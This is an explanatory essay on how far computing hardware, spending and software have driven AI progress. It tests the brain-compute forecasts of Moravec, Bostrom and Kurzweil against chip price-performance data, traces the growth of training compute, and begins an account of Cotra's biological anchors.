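The same chip runs at different speeds for different kinds of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on computing and AI, published figures for Nvidia's H100 in *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). The chip performs about 66 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers with tensor cores, and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit integers. The thirtyfold difference comes partly from the shorter numbers and partly from the tensor cores, which do little except multiply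 matrices.

*AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (2022) found that peak speeds within any single number format had risen by at most 1.5 orders of magnitude in ten years, a factor of about 32, or a doubling every two years. Much of the growth beyond that came from lower precision. A forecaster who extends the overall trend in peak speed would be counting on similar gains to continue, but a 4-bit format can be halved only twice more. Developers also take time to adopt each new format for training. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found a delay of three to four years.

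Short numbers also make it harder to compare modern chips with the MIPS of the 1990s. An instruction in 1997 might add two whole numbers, fetch a value from memory or select the program's next step. A FLOP is only ever arithmetic, and a combined multiplication and addition counts as two. The peak speed of a graphics processor also assumes that all its units are doing the same calculation, so a program that makes one decision after another runs far below that speed.

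The comparison is fairest for the task on which Moravec based his estimate. His robot vision programs looked for edges and motion by repeating one short calculation at a million points of an image, and brightness values don't need 32 bits. A graphics processor is well suited to that work. Scaling up from the retina assumes that it is equally suited to everything else a brain does, which may not be true.

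### What a dollar buys

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu collected the prices and 32-bit speeds of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 for Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*. Speed per inflation-adjusted dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 models that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but they suspected that part of this difference came from laboratories buying better cards over time. Their overall estimate was about two and a half years. Epoch AI's 2023 study of AI chips, by Hobbhahn and others, found a doubling time of 2.1 years, with a range of 1.6 to 2.9.

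The newest studies give somewhat faster growth:

| Chips | Years | Numbers | Doubling of speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 graphics processors | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| AI chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 2.1 years |
| Nvidia datacentre chips | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia datacentre chips | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 2.0 years |
| AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | Adjusted for length | 1.7 years |

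The Nvidia figures come from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The speed of a chip has become a poor guide to what a dollar buys, because chip prices have risen too. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's datacentre chips grew 62 percent a year, and that of the best chip each year 69 percent, only a little below the growth of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. But Intel's new chips of the 1990s kept starting at about $1,000, while Nvidia's launch prices rose almost 15 percent a year, so speed per dollar grew 41 percent a year. The paper did not adjust prices for inflation, so real growth in speed per dollar was slightly faster. The 16-bit trend also includes a one-time gain, because chips made before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits and enter the data at their 32-bit speeds.

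The figure of 1.7 years comes from Epoch AI, which divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. To compare number formats, it multiplied operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. By this measure, a dollar bought 49 percent more each year, within a range of 36 to 66 percent. The resulting doubling time is close to the 21 months that Thompson estimated for 1994 to 2004, and even the top of the range is well below yearly doubling.

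The record covers only three years, and the growth was uneven. Speed per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Multiplying speed by number length also doesn't fully correct for the use of shorter numbers. Halving the length usually doubles the speed, which leaves the product unchanged, but Nvidia's B300 runs 3.1 times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, its product is 56 percent higher at 4 bits, so a buyer who needs 8 bits gains less than the trend suggests.

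All these studies use peak speeds and purchase prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that purchase prices leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Training an AI model typically uses between 20 and 70 percent of a chip's peak speed.

### Moravec's $1,000 computer

In 1998, Moravec forecast that a computer costing about $1,000 would reach 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in the 2020s. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a graphics card for home computers, is a natural test. It went on sale in December 2022 at an official price of $999 and had the best 32-bit speed per dollar of any chip in Epoch's 2023 study. US consumer prices rose about 80 percent between 1998 and 2022, so $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $1,800 in 2022 money.

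| Length of the numbers | Peak operations a second | For $1,000 of 2022 | For $1,000 of 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 123 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 32 bits | 61 trillion | 6.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 64 bits | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

Epoch AI's figure for the card is 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per dollar, assuming the card lasts two years. Two years is 63 million seconds, so this comes to 67 trillion operations per second for $1,000, close to the 61 trillion in the table.

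Spending the whole sum on graphics cards would be cheating a little, because a card needs a computer around it. A budget of $1,800 paid for one card and left about $800 for the rest of the machine. That computer reached 123 percent of Moravec's figure at 16 bits and 61 percent at 32. So his forecast came true at the end of 2022 if 16-bit arithmetic counts, and the machine was less than one doubling short if it doesn't. (The rest of the machine has since become dearer. Lemieux and Overton report that ordinary computer memory rose fivefold in price between September 2025 and August 2026, as factories switched to the kind that AI chips use.)

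Datacentre chips give a similar result. The average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations a second. At 16 bits per operation, that is 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second for $1,000, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> for $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

Memory is much further behind. Moravec put the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, and the AMD card has 24,000, about 1/4,000 as much. Epoch found that the memory of AI chips doubled every four years. At that pace, a card would need almost another fifty years to reach Moravec's figure. That figure was partly a guess, but a machine that matches his estimate of the brain's computing speed with so little memory is not quite the machine he described.

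### The forecasts and their outcomes

| Forecaster | Quantity | Predicted date | Date reached | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988) | 10<sup>13</sup> ops in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | By 2004, for about $6 million | Moravec |
| Moravec (1988) | 10<sup>13</sup> ops for $1,000 | By 2030 | About 2016, at 32 bits | Estimated from Epoch AI |
| Bostrom | 10<sup>14</sup> ops in the fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 | Bostrom |
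| Bostrom | 10<sup>17</sup> ops in the fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | By 2020 | Patterson |
| Moravec (1998) | 10<sup>14</sup> ops for $1,000 | 2020s | End of 2022, at 16 bits | AMD's price and specifications |
| Kurzweil (2001) | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> ops for $1,000 | 2020–2023 | Not reached by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Joy | About 10<sup>15</sup> ops in a personal computer | 2030 | An eighth of it by the end of 2022 | AMD's specifications |

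The estimate of 2016 comes from counting back from the AMD card at one doubling every two and a half years.

Bostrom's forecasts for supercomputers held. Fugaku's speed was more than four times his rounded upper bound of 10<sup>17</sup>, and it also exceeded the unrounded 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Steady growth between ASCI Red and Fugaku would have reached 10<sup>17</sup> at about the start of 2018, near the middle of his range. The record speed had doubled about every 15 months, halfway between the two doubling times he used. These speeds are for 64-bit arithmetic, so the growth did not come from using shorter numbers.

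Moravec's forecasts also held, and Joy's is still open. Reaching 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would take three doublings from the level of the 2022 computer. If each doubling takes 2.1 to 2.5 years, that would happen between early 2029 and mid-2030.

Kurzweil's forecast was too high. At the end of 2022, $1,000 in 2000 dollars bought a computer about 160 times too slow to match his figure for the brain at 16-bit precision, or 330 times too slow at 32-bit. He assumed special circuits for neural networks, so datacentre chips may be a fairer test. At the end of 2025, the same money bought datacentre computing that was still 120 times too slow at 16 bits and 30 times too slow at 4 bits. His later figure for the brain, 10<sup>16</sup>, halves all these factors. If speed per dollar keeps growing 49 percent a year, $1,000 will buy enough computing to match his original figure around 2034 at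 4 bits or 2037 at 16 bits.

### How much of the error came from yearly doubling

Kurzweil's formula required almost 23 doublings between 2000 and 2023, or about one a year. The computer of late 2022 was fewer than 16 doublings above his own starting point of 2.5 billion calculations a second, or about one doubling every 18 months. The six-month error in the doubling time, compounded over more than two decades, left a shortfall of about seven doublings, which accounts for the whole factor of 160.

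Moravec also believed in yearly doubling, but his published forecast avoided the error because he allowed time for the trend to slow. Computing power doubled 20 times from the 100 MIPS of 1997 to the computer of 2022, or about once every 15 months.

That is faster than any of the price-performance studies would suggest. At one doubling every two and a half years, counting from 1997, Moravec's machine would have arrived around 2047. The difference comes from a change in what people count. Ordinary computers ran at about 1,000 MIPS in 2000. If their speed grew 52 percent a year until 2003, 29 percent a year until 2013 and then doubled every decade, a rough estimate puts them at 80,000 MIPS by 2022. On that measure, Moravec's forecast was too high by a factor of more than a thousand.

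Only about ten of the 20 doublings came from faster execution of ordinary programs. The other ten came from graphics processors, including one that came from using numbers half as long. This estimate compares benchmark results with peak speeds, so it somewhat overstates the gain from graphics processors, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Moravec's forecast was right for a machine that repeats the same arithmetic across a large amount of data, but it would have been badly wrong for one that runs any program a million times as fast as the computers of 1997.

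Bostrom had expected brain-like computation to divide easily among many moderately fast processors. Neural networks did divide that way, and they also worked with low-precision numbers, which none of these forecasts had relied on.

### What AI could do at each threshold

Hardware dates are the easier half of the forecasts. Moravec and his contemporaries cared about them because they expected intelligent machines to follow.

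When Virginia Tech's supercomputer passed 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, Moravec reported that in his own field, a company called SEEGRID was building vehicles that steered themselves by sight. Their onboard computers performed about a billion operations a second, which he equated with the brainpower of a guppy. The following year Blue Gene/L passed 10<sup>14</sup>, and Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough. He mentioned the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, so even people who wanted to copy the brain did not regard 10<sup>14</sup> as enough.

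The advance that mattered most for later AI was AlexNet, in 2012. It ran on two graphics cards that together had about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain. AlexNet learned which features of an image to look for, while earlier programs had relied on features that people designed.

In 2020, Fugaku's speed was well above Bostrom's upper bound, but nobody was simulating a human brain on it. That year's notable AI system was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that renting the computing to train it cost at least $4.6 million, far less than the price of a record-setting supercomputer.

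The AMD card went on sale about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time $1,000 bought Moravec's brain-equivalent, a computer program could hold a conversation, write essays and produce working code, although it also made elementary mistakes and could not do most people's jobs. If 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second was enough at any price, the delay *L* between hardware and intelligence had by then lasted 17 years, counting from Blue Gene/L, but it had barely begun if the machine also had to cost $1,000.

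ChatGPT ran on datacentre chips, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the performance of the best AI systems becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. A home computer with roughly the arithmetic speed that Moravec estimated for the human brain could therefore run systems as capable as those that had recently been the best in the world.

The $1,800 home computer could not have trained these AI models. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, hardware worth $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. If each chip ran at the H100's 16-bit speed, the machine reached 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. That is ten times the figure for simulating a brain at Blue Brain's level of detail, and about 1.6 million times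 the speed of the home computer. Moravec had expected manufacturers to train their robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside each robot.

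## Training compute since 2010: chips, spending and software

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil asked how many operations per second a computer needs to do the work of a brain. That rate is the right measure for running a mind that already exists, but developers must first train a modern AI system, and training compute is a total number of operations, measured in FLOP. A slow machine can reach the same total by running longer, and a company can reach it sooner by connecting more chips. Training compute can therefore grow much faster than chips improve, as long as someone pays for it.

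*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard approximation that training a language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes another four operations. Running the finished model takes only the first two.

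GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so it needs about 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations to produce one token. With enough memory, a computer running at Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second could produce nearly 300 tokens a second. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which would take the same computer 95 years.

### Seventy years of training runs

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated how much computation it took to train each of 123 milestone systems. They fitted trends to 121 of them, published between 1952 and 2022. Before deep learning took off around 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months (range 17 to 29). Afterwards it doubled about every six months (range four to nine).

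The earlier trend rests on only 19 systems in 58 years, which is enough to show an average pace close to Moore's law but too few to show much about any single decade. In 2019 OpenAI extended its own data back to 1959, found that training compute in the earlier period doubled about every two years, and saw little effect from the slumps in AI funding. This fits badly with Moravec's account, in which AI researchers were stuck at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Perhaps the milestone systems ran on better machines than most laboratories had, or ran for longer. OpenAI also aimed for these early estimates to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

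From late 2015, a few systems used far more training compute than the rest, beginning with AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to 16 such systems, which started 100 to 1,000 times higher and doubled about every ten months. They chose the systems by intuition and found a statistical criterion afterwards, and they said they were not confident in separating these systems from the others.

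The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Training compute had risen 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase. In the original wording, as quoted by AI Impacts, OpenAI used an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law and got a 12-fold increase.

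That pace did not last. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have raised the record several hundredfold. OpenAI had based its trend on only 15 systems, and the last, AlphaGo Zero, was atypical because most of its computing went into playing simulated games to generate its own training data. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* adds that the trend describes only the best-funded projects. If progress depends on the computers that typical researchers have, the trend is a poor guide to it. Hanson had raised the same issue with Moravec in 1998.

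Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of figures updated in 2026, estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The uncertainty range is a factor of four to six per year.

To check an earlier estimate that training compute was growing four to five times a year, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3. The projection for March 2023 was 1 to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and GPT-4, released that month, used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. But the data behind the estimate included models from 2023. A forecaster using only data from before GPT-3 would have found growth of anywhere from three to seven times a year, which gives a tenfold range for GPT-4's training compute.

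| System | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Operations counted, and checked against running time |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Published details |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Hardware and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Hardware and test scores |
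| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Hardware, duration and company statements |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Largest known run in September 2026 |

Training compute rose a billionfold between AlexNet and Grok 4, which is about 30 doublings in 13 years. Doubling every two years would have raised it roughly 90-fold.

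The later estimates are much less certain than the early ones because companies have stopped publishing the details. When developers give too little information, Epoch AI infers training compute from test scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose training compute was known. Epoch AI gives no estimate for several recent models. In September 2026, the largest run it listed was Grok 4, released more than a year earlier. If the record kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by then, but Epoch's list has no estimate that high.

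### Half a doubling a year from better chips

Training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles about 2.3 times a year. Doubling every two years accounts for only half a doubling a year, or a factor of 1.41. The remaining factor of about 3.5 has to come from larger budgets, more chips and longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, almost exactly the same amount.

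Epoch AI has also measured the parts directly, for large models since 2018. The speed of the chips rose 1.41 times a year, the number of chips 1.69 times and the length of the runs 1.53 times. On a logarithmic scale, that makes faster chips responsible for about a quarter of the growth, additional chips for two fifths and longer runs for a third. (The three factors multiply to 3.65, less than the 4.17 that Epoch found for training compute itself, because the details are missing for different models in each case.)

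Chip speed overstates growth in computing per dollar, the measure that the 1990s forecasters extrapolated, because chip prices have also risen. Even so, if chip speed had doubled every two years and nothing else had contributed, training compute would have taken about 38 years to grow from AlexNet's level to GPT-3's, rather than the eight it took.

Much of the early growth in training compute used existing hardware. Chip makers were producing close to 100 million graphics processors a year for video games before ChatGPT appeared, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Epoch AI finds that growth in the training compute of frontier models slowed after about 2018, from more than fivefold a year to about fourfold. One plausible reason is that a laboratory could reach about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP on a modest cluster of such chips but needed large dedicated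 clusters to go further.

Data on those clusters agree with the decomposition. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips per machine and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power demand by a factor of 2.0. A dollar therefore bought about 30 percent more speed each year (2.5 divided by 1.9 is about 1.3). At that rate, speed per dollar doubles in about two and a half years, similar to what the studies of single chips found.

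Training compute grew faster than 2.5 times a year for two further reasons. The performance of company-owned machines grew faster than that of government ones, at 3.0 times a year if each machine is measured in its fastest suitable number format. Training runs also became about 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth in training compute of about 4.2 times a year.

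Companies owned less than 40 percent of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. Moravec had expected nobody to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a machine to do AI, and for about twenty years he was right. According to Pilz and colleagues, this changed as systems such as GPT-3 found commercial uses and attracted investment. That investment paid for larger machines and more capable systems, which brought in more users and more money. Moravec had compared the price of a computer with that of a single worker, but a company that trains one model and rents it to millions of customers can afford a far more expensive machine.

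### How much software contributed

Researchers measure software progress by algorithmic efficiency, or how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. In image recognition, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained published programs and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. The computation needed had halved about every 15 months.

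For language models, Ho and colleagues used published results for 231 models. They started from a formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

The loss falls towards *E* as the model and its training text grow. They then assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing *N* and *D* exponentially over time, and looked for the growth rates that best fit the record. The computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly five to 14. Better software therefore makes a given amount of computing 2.8 times as effective each year if the halving time is eight months, or 1.8 times if it is 14. In either case, they attribute more of the improvement from 2012 to 2023 to increased computing than to better methods.

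Newer models were also larger, so the fit, which ties improvement to the date, may count some of the improvement from size as software progress. Correcting for this might cut the estimated gain from software by a factor of about ten, according to an analysis by Whitfill cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for this gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period, and found that the inventions together gave less than a tenfold gain. Including the gains that other studies report for inventions they had not tested, the total was still less than 100-fold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement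 over the older type of network, but the full combination achieved a 7.9-fold improvement.

Most of the missing gain appeared only at larger scale. The older network, an LSTM, reads text one token at a time, while the transformer, introduced in 2017, processes many tokens at once during training. To reach an easy loss target, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation, and to reach a harder one, about a twenty-ninth. If the losses of the two designs fall as *C*<sup>−*a*</sup> and *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *C* is the training compute and *b* is larger than *a*, the transformer's advantage grows without limit, in proportion to *C*<sup>(*b*/*a*) − 1</sup>.

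Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the largest models of 2023 and obtained a gain of 3,360 times. Two changes, the transformer and a correction published in 2022 to the balance between model size and the amount of training text, account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers many orders of magnitude and could be very inaccurate.

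| Field and years | Gain in efficiency | Computation halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 44 times | 15 months |
| Language, 2012–2023, fitted to published results | about 22,000 times | 8 to 9 months |
| Language, same years, experiments on small models | under 100 times | 20 months or more |
| Language, same years, extended to 2023 scale | 3,360 times | 11 months |

If the experiments are right, the gains from better software depended on the hardware available, so the contributions of the two cannot simply be added together. A laboratory that had received the transformer in 2017 but kept its computers from 2012 would have gained much less from it than one with new machines. Some of what looks like steady software progress would then result from spending on computing, which grew about fourfold a year over the same period.

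Software had made large gains elsewhere too, even in the years when Lanier complained that it was not keeping up with hardware. According to one review that Ho and colleagues summarise, better algorithms made software for linear programming, a method of allocating resources, more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. But progress is very uneven. In a survey of over 100 families of algorithms, 30 to 43 percent improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, and many hardly improved at all.

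### Old programs on new machines

Running old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware separates the effects of software and hardware more cleanly. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this in 2020 with SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999 handled about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019, so software and hardware contributed about equally to progress over those two decades.

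By one test, hardware has contributed considerably more than software to progress in computer chess. The astrophysicist Michael Hippke compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a free program about twenty years newer. A team could have matched the 1995 winner while spending about 50 times less on computing if it had used the newer program, or well over 1,000 times less if it had run the old program on newer hardware. Over two decades, a fiftyfold gain is a doubling every three and a half years, and a thousandfold gain is a doubling every two years.

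When the target is the playing strength of 2015, however, software looks more important than hardware, because Fritz gains less and less from each additional doubling of speed, and no realistic amount of computing brings it up to the newer program's level. The two results are consistent because they measure different things. Measuring how much less computing an old achievement now needs covers only the range where the old program still worked well, and the gap between programs is widest outside that range. The same is true of the LSTM and the transformer.

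No existing program has reached human-level intelligence, so the computing needed to match past achievements is easier to measure but less relevant to a forecast. Estimating how much computing today's methods would need to reach human level requires assuming that those methods will keep improving with more computing until they reach it.

In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, although hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten suggested that designing better machines might work the same way. If a machine's intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its logarithm, it would reach about *T* log *T* after time *T*. This is only slightly faster than linear growth, so the runaway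 growth that Good and Yudkowsky described would not happen.

Felten's argument depends heavily on the scale. A player rated 100 points above another expects to win 64 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.78 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78 again. When a rating rises in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially, so returns measured in odds do not diminish. Felten called the rating the natural measure of chess skill, which is reasonable, but nobody has established a natural measure of the ability to design machines. Returns there could appear to diminish or to increase, depending on the measure chosen.

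### Did computing drive the progress?

AlexNet is the usual evidence that it did. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the detailed part of its 2018 analysis, notes that hardly anyone used graphics processors for machine learning before 2012. AlexNet trained on two of them for five to six days. The same work would have taken almost five months on an ordinary four-core processor of the time, assuming it ran at 17 percent of its peak speed, OpenAI's usual figure. Few researchers would have spent five months on each attempt at a new design, as Moravec had found with his robot vehicle.

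Training AlexNet would have taken about 160 years on a 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997. ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of that year, could have done it in less than three weeks on the same assumption about efficiency. The necessary speed therefore existed 15 years before AlexNet, but at a price no AI researcher could pay. AlexNet also relied on 1.2 million labelled photographs and some training techniques that did not exist in 1997, so it is good evidence that cheap computing was necessary but not evidence that it was sufficient.

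Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that over seventy years the methods that eventually worked best were general ones that could use more computation, above all search and learning. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first but later held them back, and simpler methods that used more computation overtook theirs. He thought the underlying cause was the falling cost of computation.

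One objection is that someone has to invent the methods that can use the computing. If both are given a thousand times the computing budget, an LSTM is still worse than a transformer, and the gap widens as the budget grows. OpenAI lists the paper that introduced the transformer among important results that used modest amounts of computing. Its training run took about 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and GPT-3 later used about 40,000 times as much. Sutton could accept all of this, since he was recommending which methods to look for, but it means that we can't predict from the hardware trend alone when researchers will find them.

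The causes of AI's progress are also hard to separate, because computing, data, research staff and investment all rose after 2012. A chart of any one of them would resemble a chart of AI's abilities. Computing is a better explanation in one respect, because it grew by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers grew by only a few. Tests that vary hardware and software separately, as in chess, support a large role for computing but cannot show what fixed percentage of the progress it caused.

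Recently, the largest training run has not always produced the best system. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less computing in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improved methods. These cases weaken the link between the computing used to train a model and the model's quality. They are weaker evidence against the broader claim that progress depends on computing, because laboratories find better methods partly by running experiments, which also take computing. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more computing than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on computing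 for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### What could slow the growth

Rising spending made training compute grow faster than Moore's law, but spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. In 2018 OpenAI thought the largest training runs used hardware costing a few million dollars. The Colossus supercomputer cost about $7 billion in 2025, roughly a thousand times as much. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if costs keep rising 1.9 times a year, the leading machine of June 2030 will cost $200 billion. They thought companies could probably pay for it, given commitments such as the $500 billion Stargate project. At the same rate, one machine would cost a trillion dollars two and a half years later, equal to OpenAI's 2018 figure for the world's yearly spending on hardware.

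Cost estimates for single training runs are smaller, because a run uses up only part of a machine's working life. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that these costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projects that the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that economists and investors already worry that technology companies are spending money faster than they can earn it back. Similar booms in railways, electrification and the early internet were each followed by a recession or a crash.

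Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the tighter limit. The machine they projected for 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Chips become more efficient, but only by about 1.34 times a year, so most growth in computing needs more electricity. Companies could spread one training run over several sites to draw on several power supplies.

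So far construction has kept up. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Measured at the H100's 16-bit speed, that is over seven times the computing power Colossus had in March 2025, which is ahead of the trend. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

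Supplying electricity to the whole industry is harder than supplying any single site. Satariano and colleagues report that about 20 million AI chips are in use in 2026 and cite a forecast of about 200 million by the end of 2028. Colossus needed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 200 million chips would need 300 gigawatts, roughly the output of 300 nuclear reactors. Data centres have already set off local protests over electricity prices, water and the environment, and have become an issue in the American elections of November 2026.

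If power and the length of training runs stopped growing, training compute could rise only as fast as chips became more efficient, doubling about every 28 months. If budgets stopped growing instead, training compute would rise with computing per dollar, which has recently grown 49 percent a year and at that rate doubles every 21 months. Either limit would return AI to roughly the rate of improvement that forecasters assumed in the 1990s.

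Memory could become a limit too. If training compute grows fivefold a year and developers increase model size and training text in equal proportion, as the 2022 correction recommends, the number of parameters grows 2.2-fold a year. The memory on an AI chip has grown only about 19 percent a year. Each copy of a model therefore needs almost twice as many chips every year to hold it, unless developers can store it more compactly. The fivefold rise in memory prices by August 2026 suggests that supply was already short.

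The useful length of a training run is limited because a run uses the chips and methods available when it starts, while a competitor who starts later gets better ones. Suppose that chips and software together improve by a factor *G* each year, and that a laboratory must finish by a fixed date. The effective compute of a run lasting *d* years is then proportional to *d* × *G*<sup>−*d*</sup>, which is largest when *d* = 1/ln *G*. If chips improve 1.41 times a year and software 2.8 times, the best length is just under nine months, and a laboratory planning a longer run would do better to start later. Epoch AI expects that training compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with still more chips.

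## Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors and the dispute over them

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, revived the brain-based forecasts of the 1990s and added the cost of training. She asked how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI, and when somebody could afford them. She estimated the number of operations using several quantities from biology, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a weight.

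Cotra posted the work online as *Draft report on AI timelines*. It runs to more than 200 pages with appendices, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. Although it remained a draft, it became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. Holden Karnofsky, who summarised it for lay readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, considered it, with some caveats, the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew of.

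### Carlsmith's range for the brain

Cotra drew on an estimate of the brain's computing power by her colleague Carlsmith, whose main method counts the signals that pass between neurons, as Bostrom's did:

- The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.
- A neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross synapses each second.
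- Reproducing the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations. The total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

Working out whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to a million operations a second per neuron, which gives the same range. Carlsmith guessed that the computation for learning would fall within that range too, and that the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, would add little. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed.

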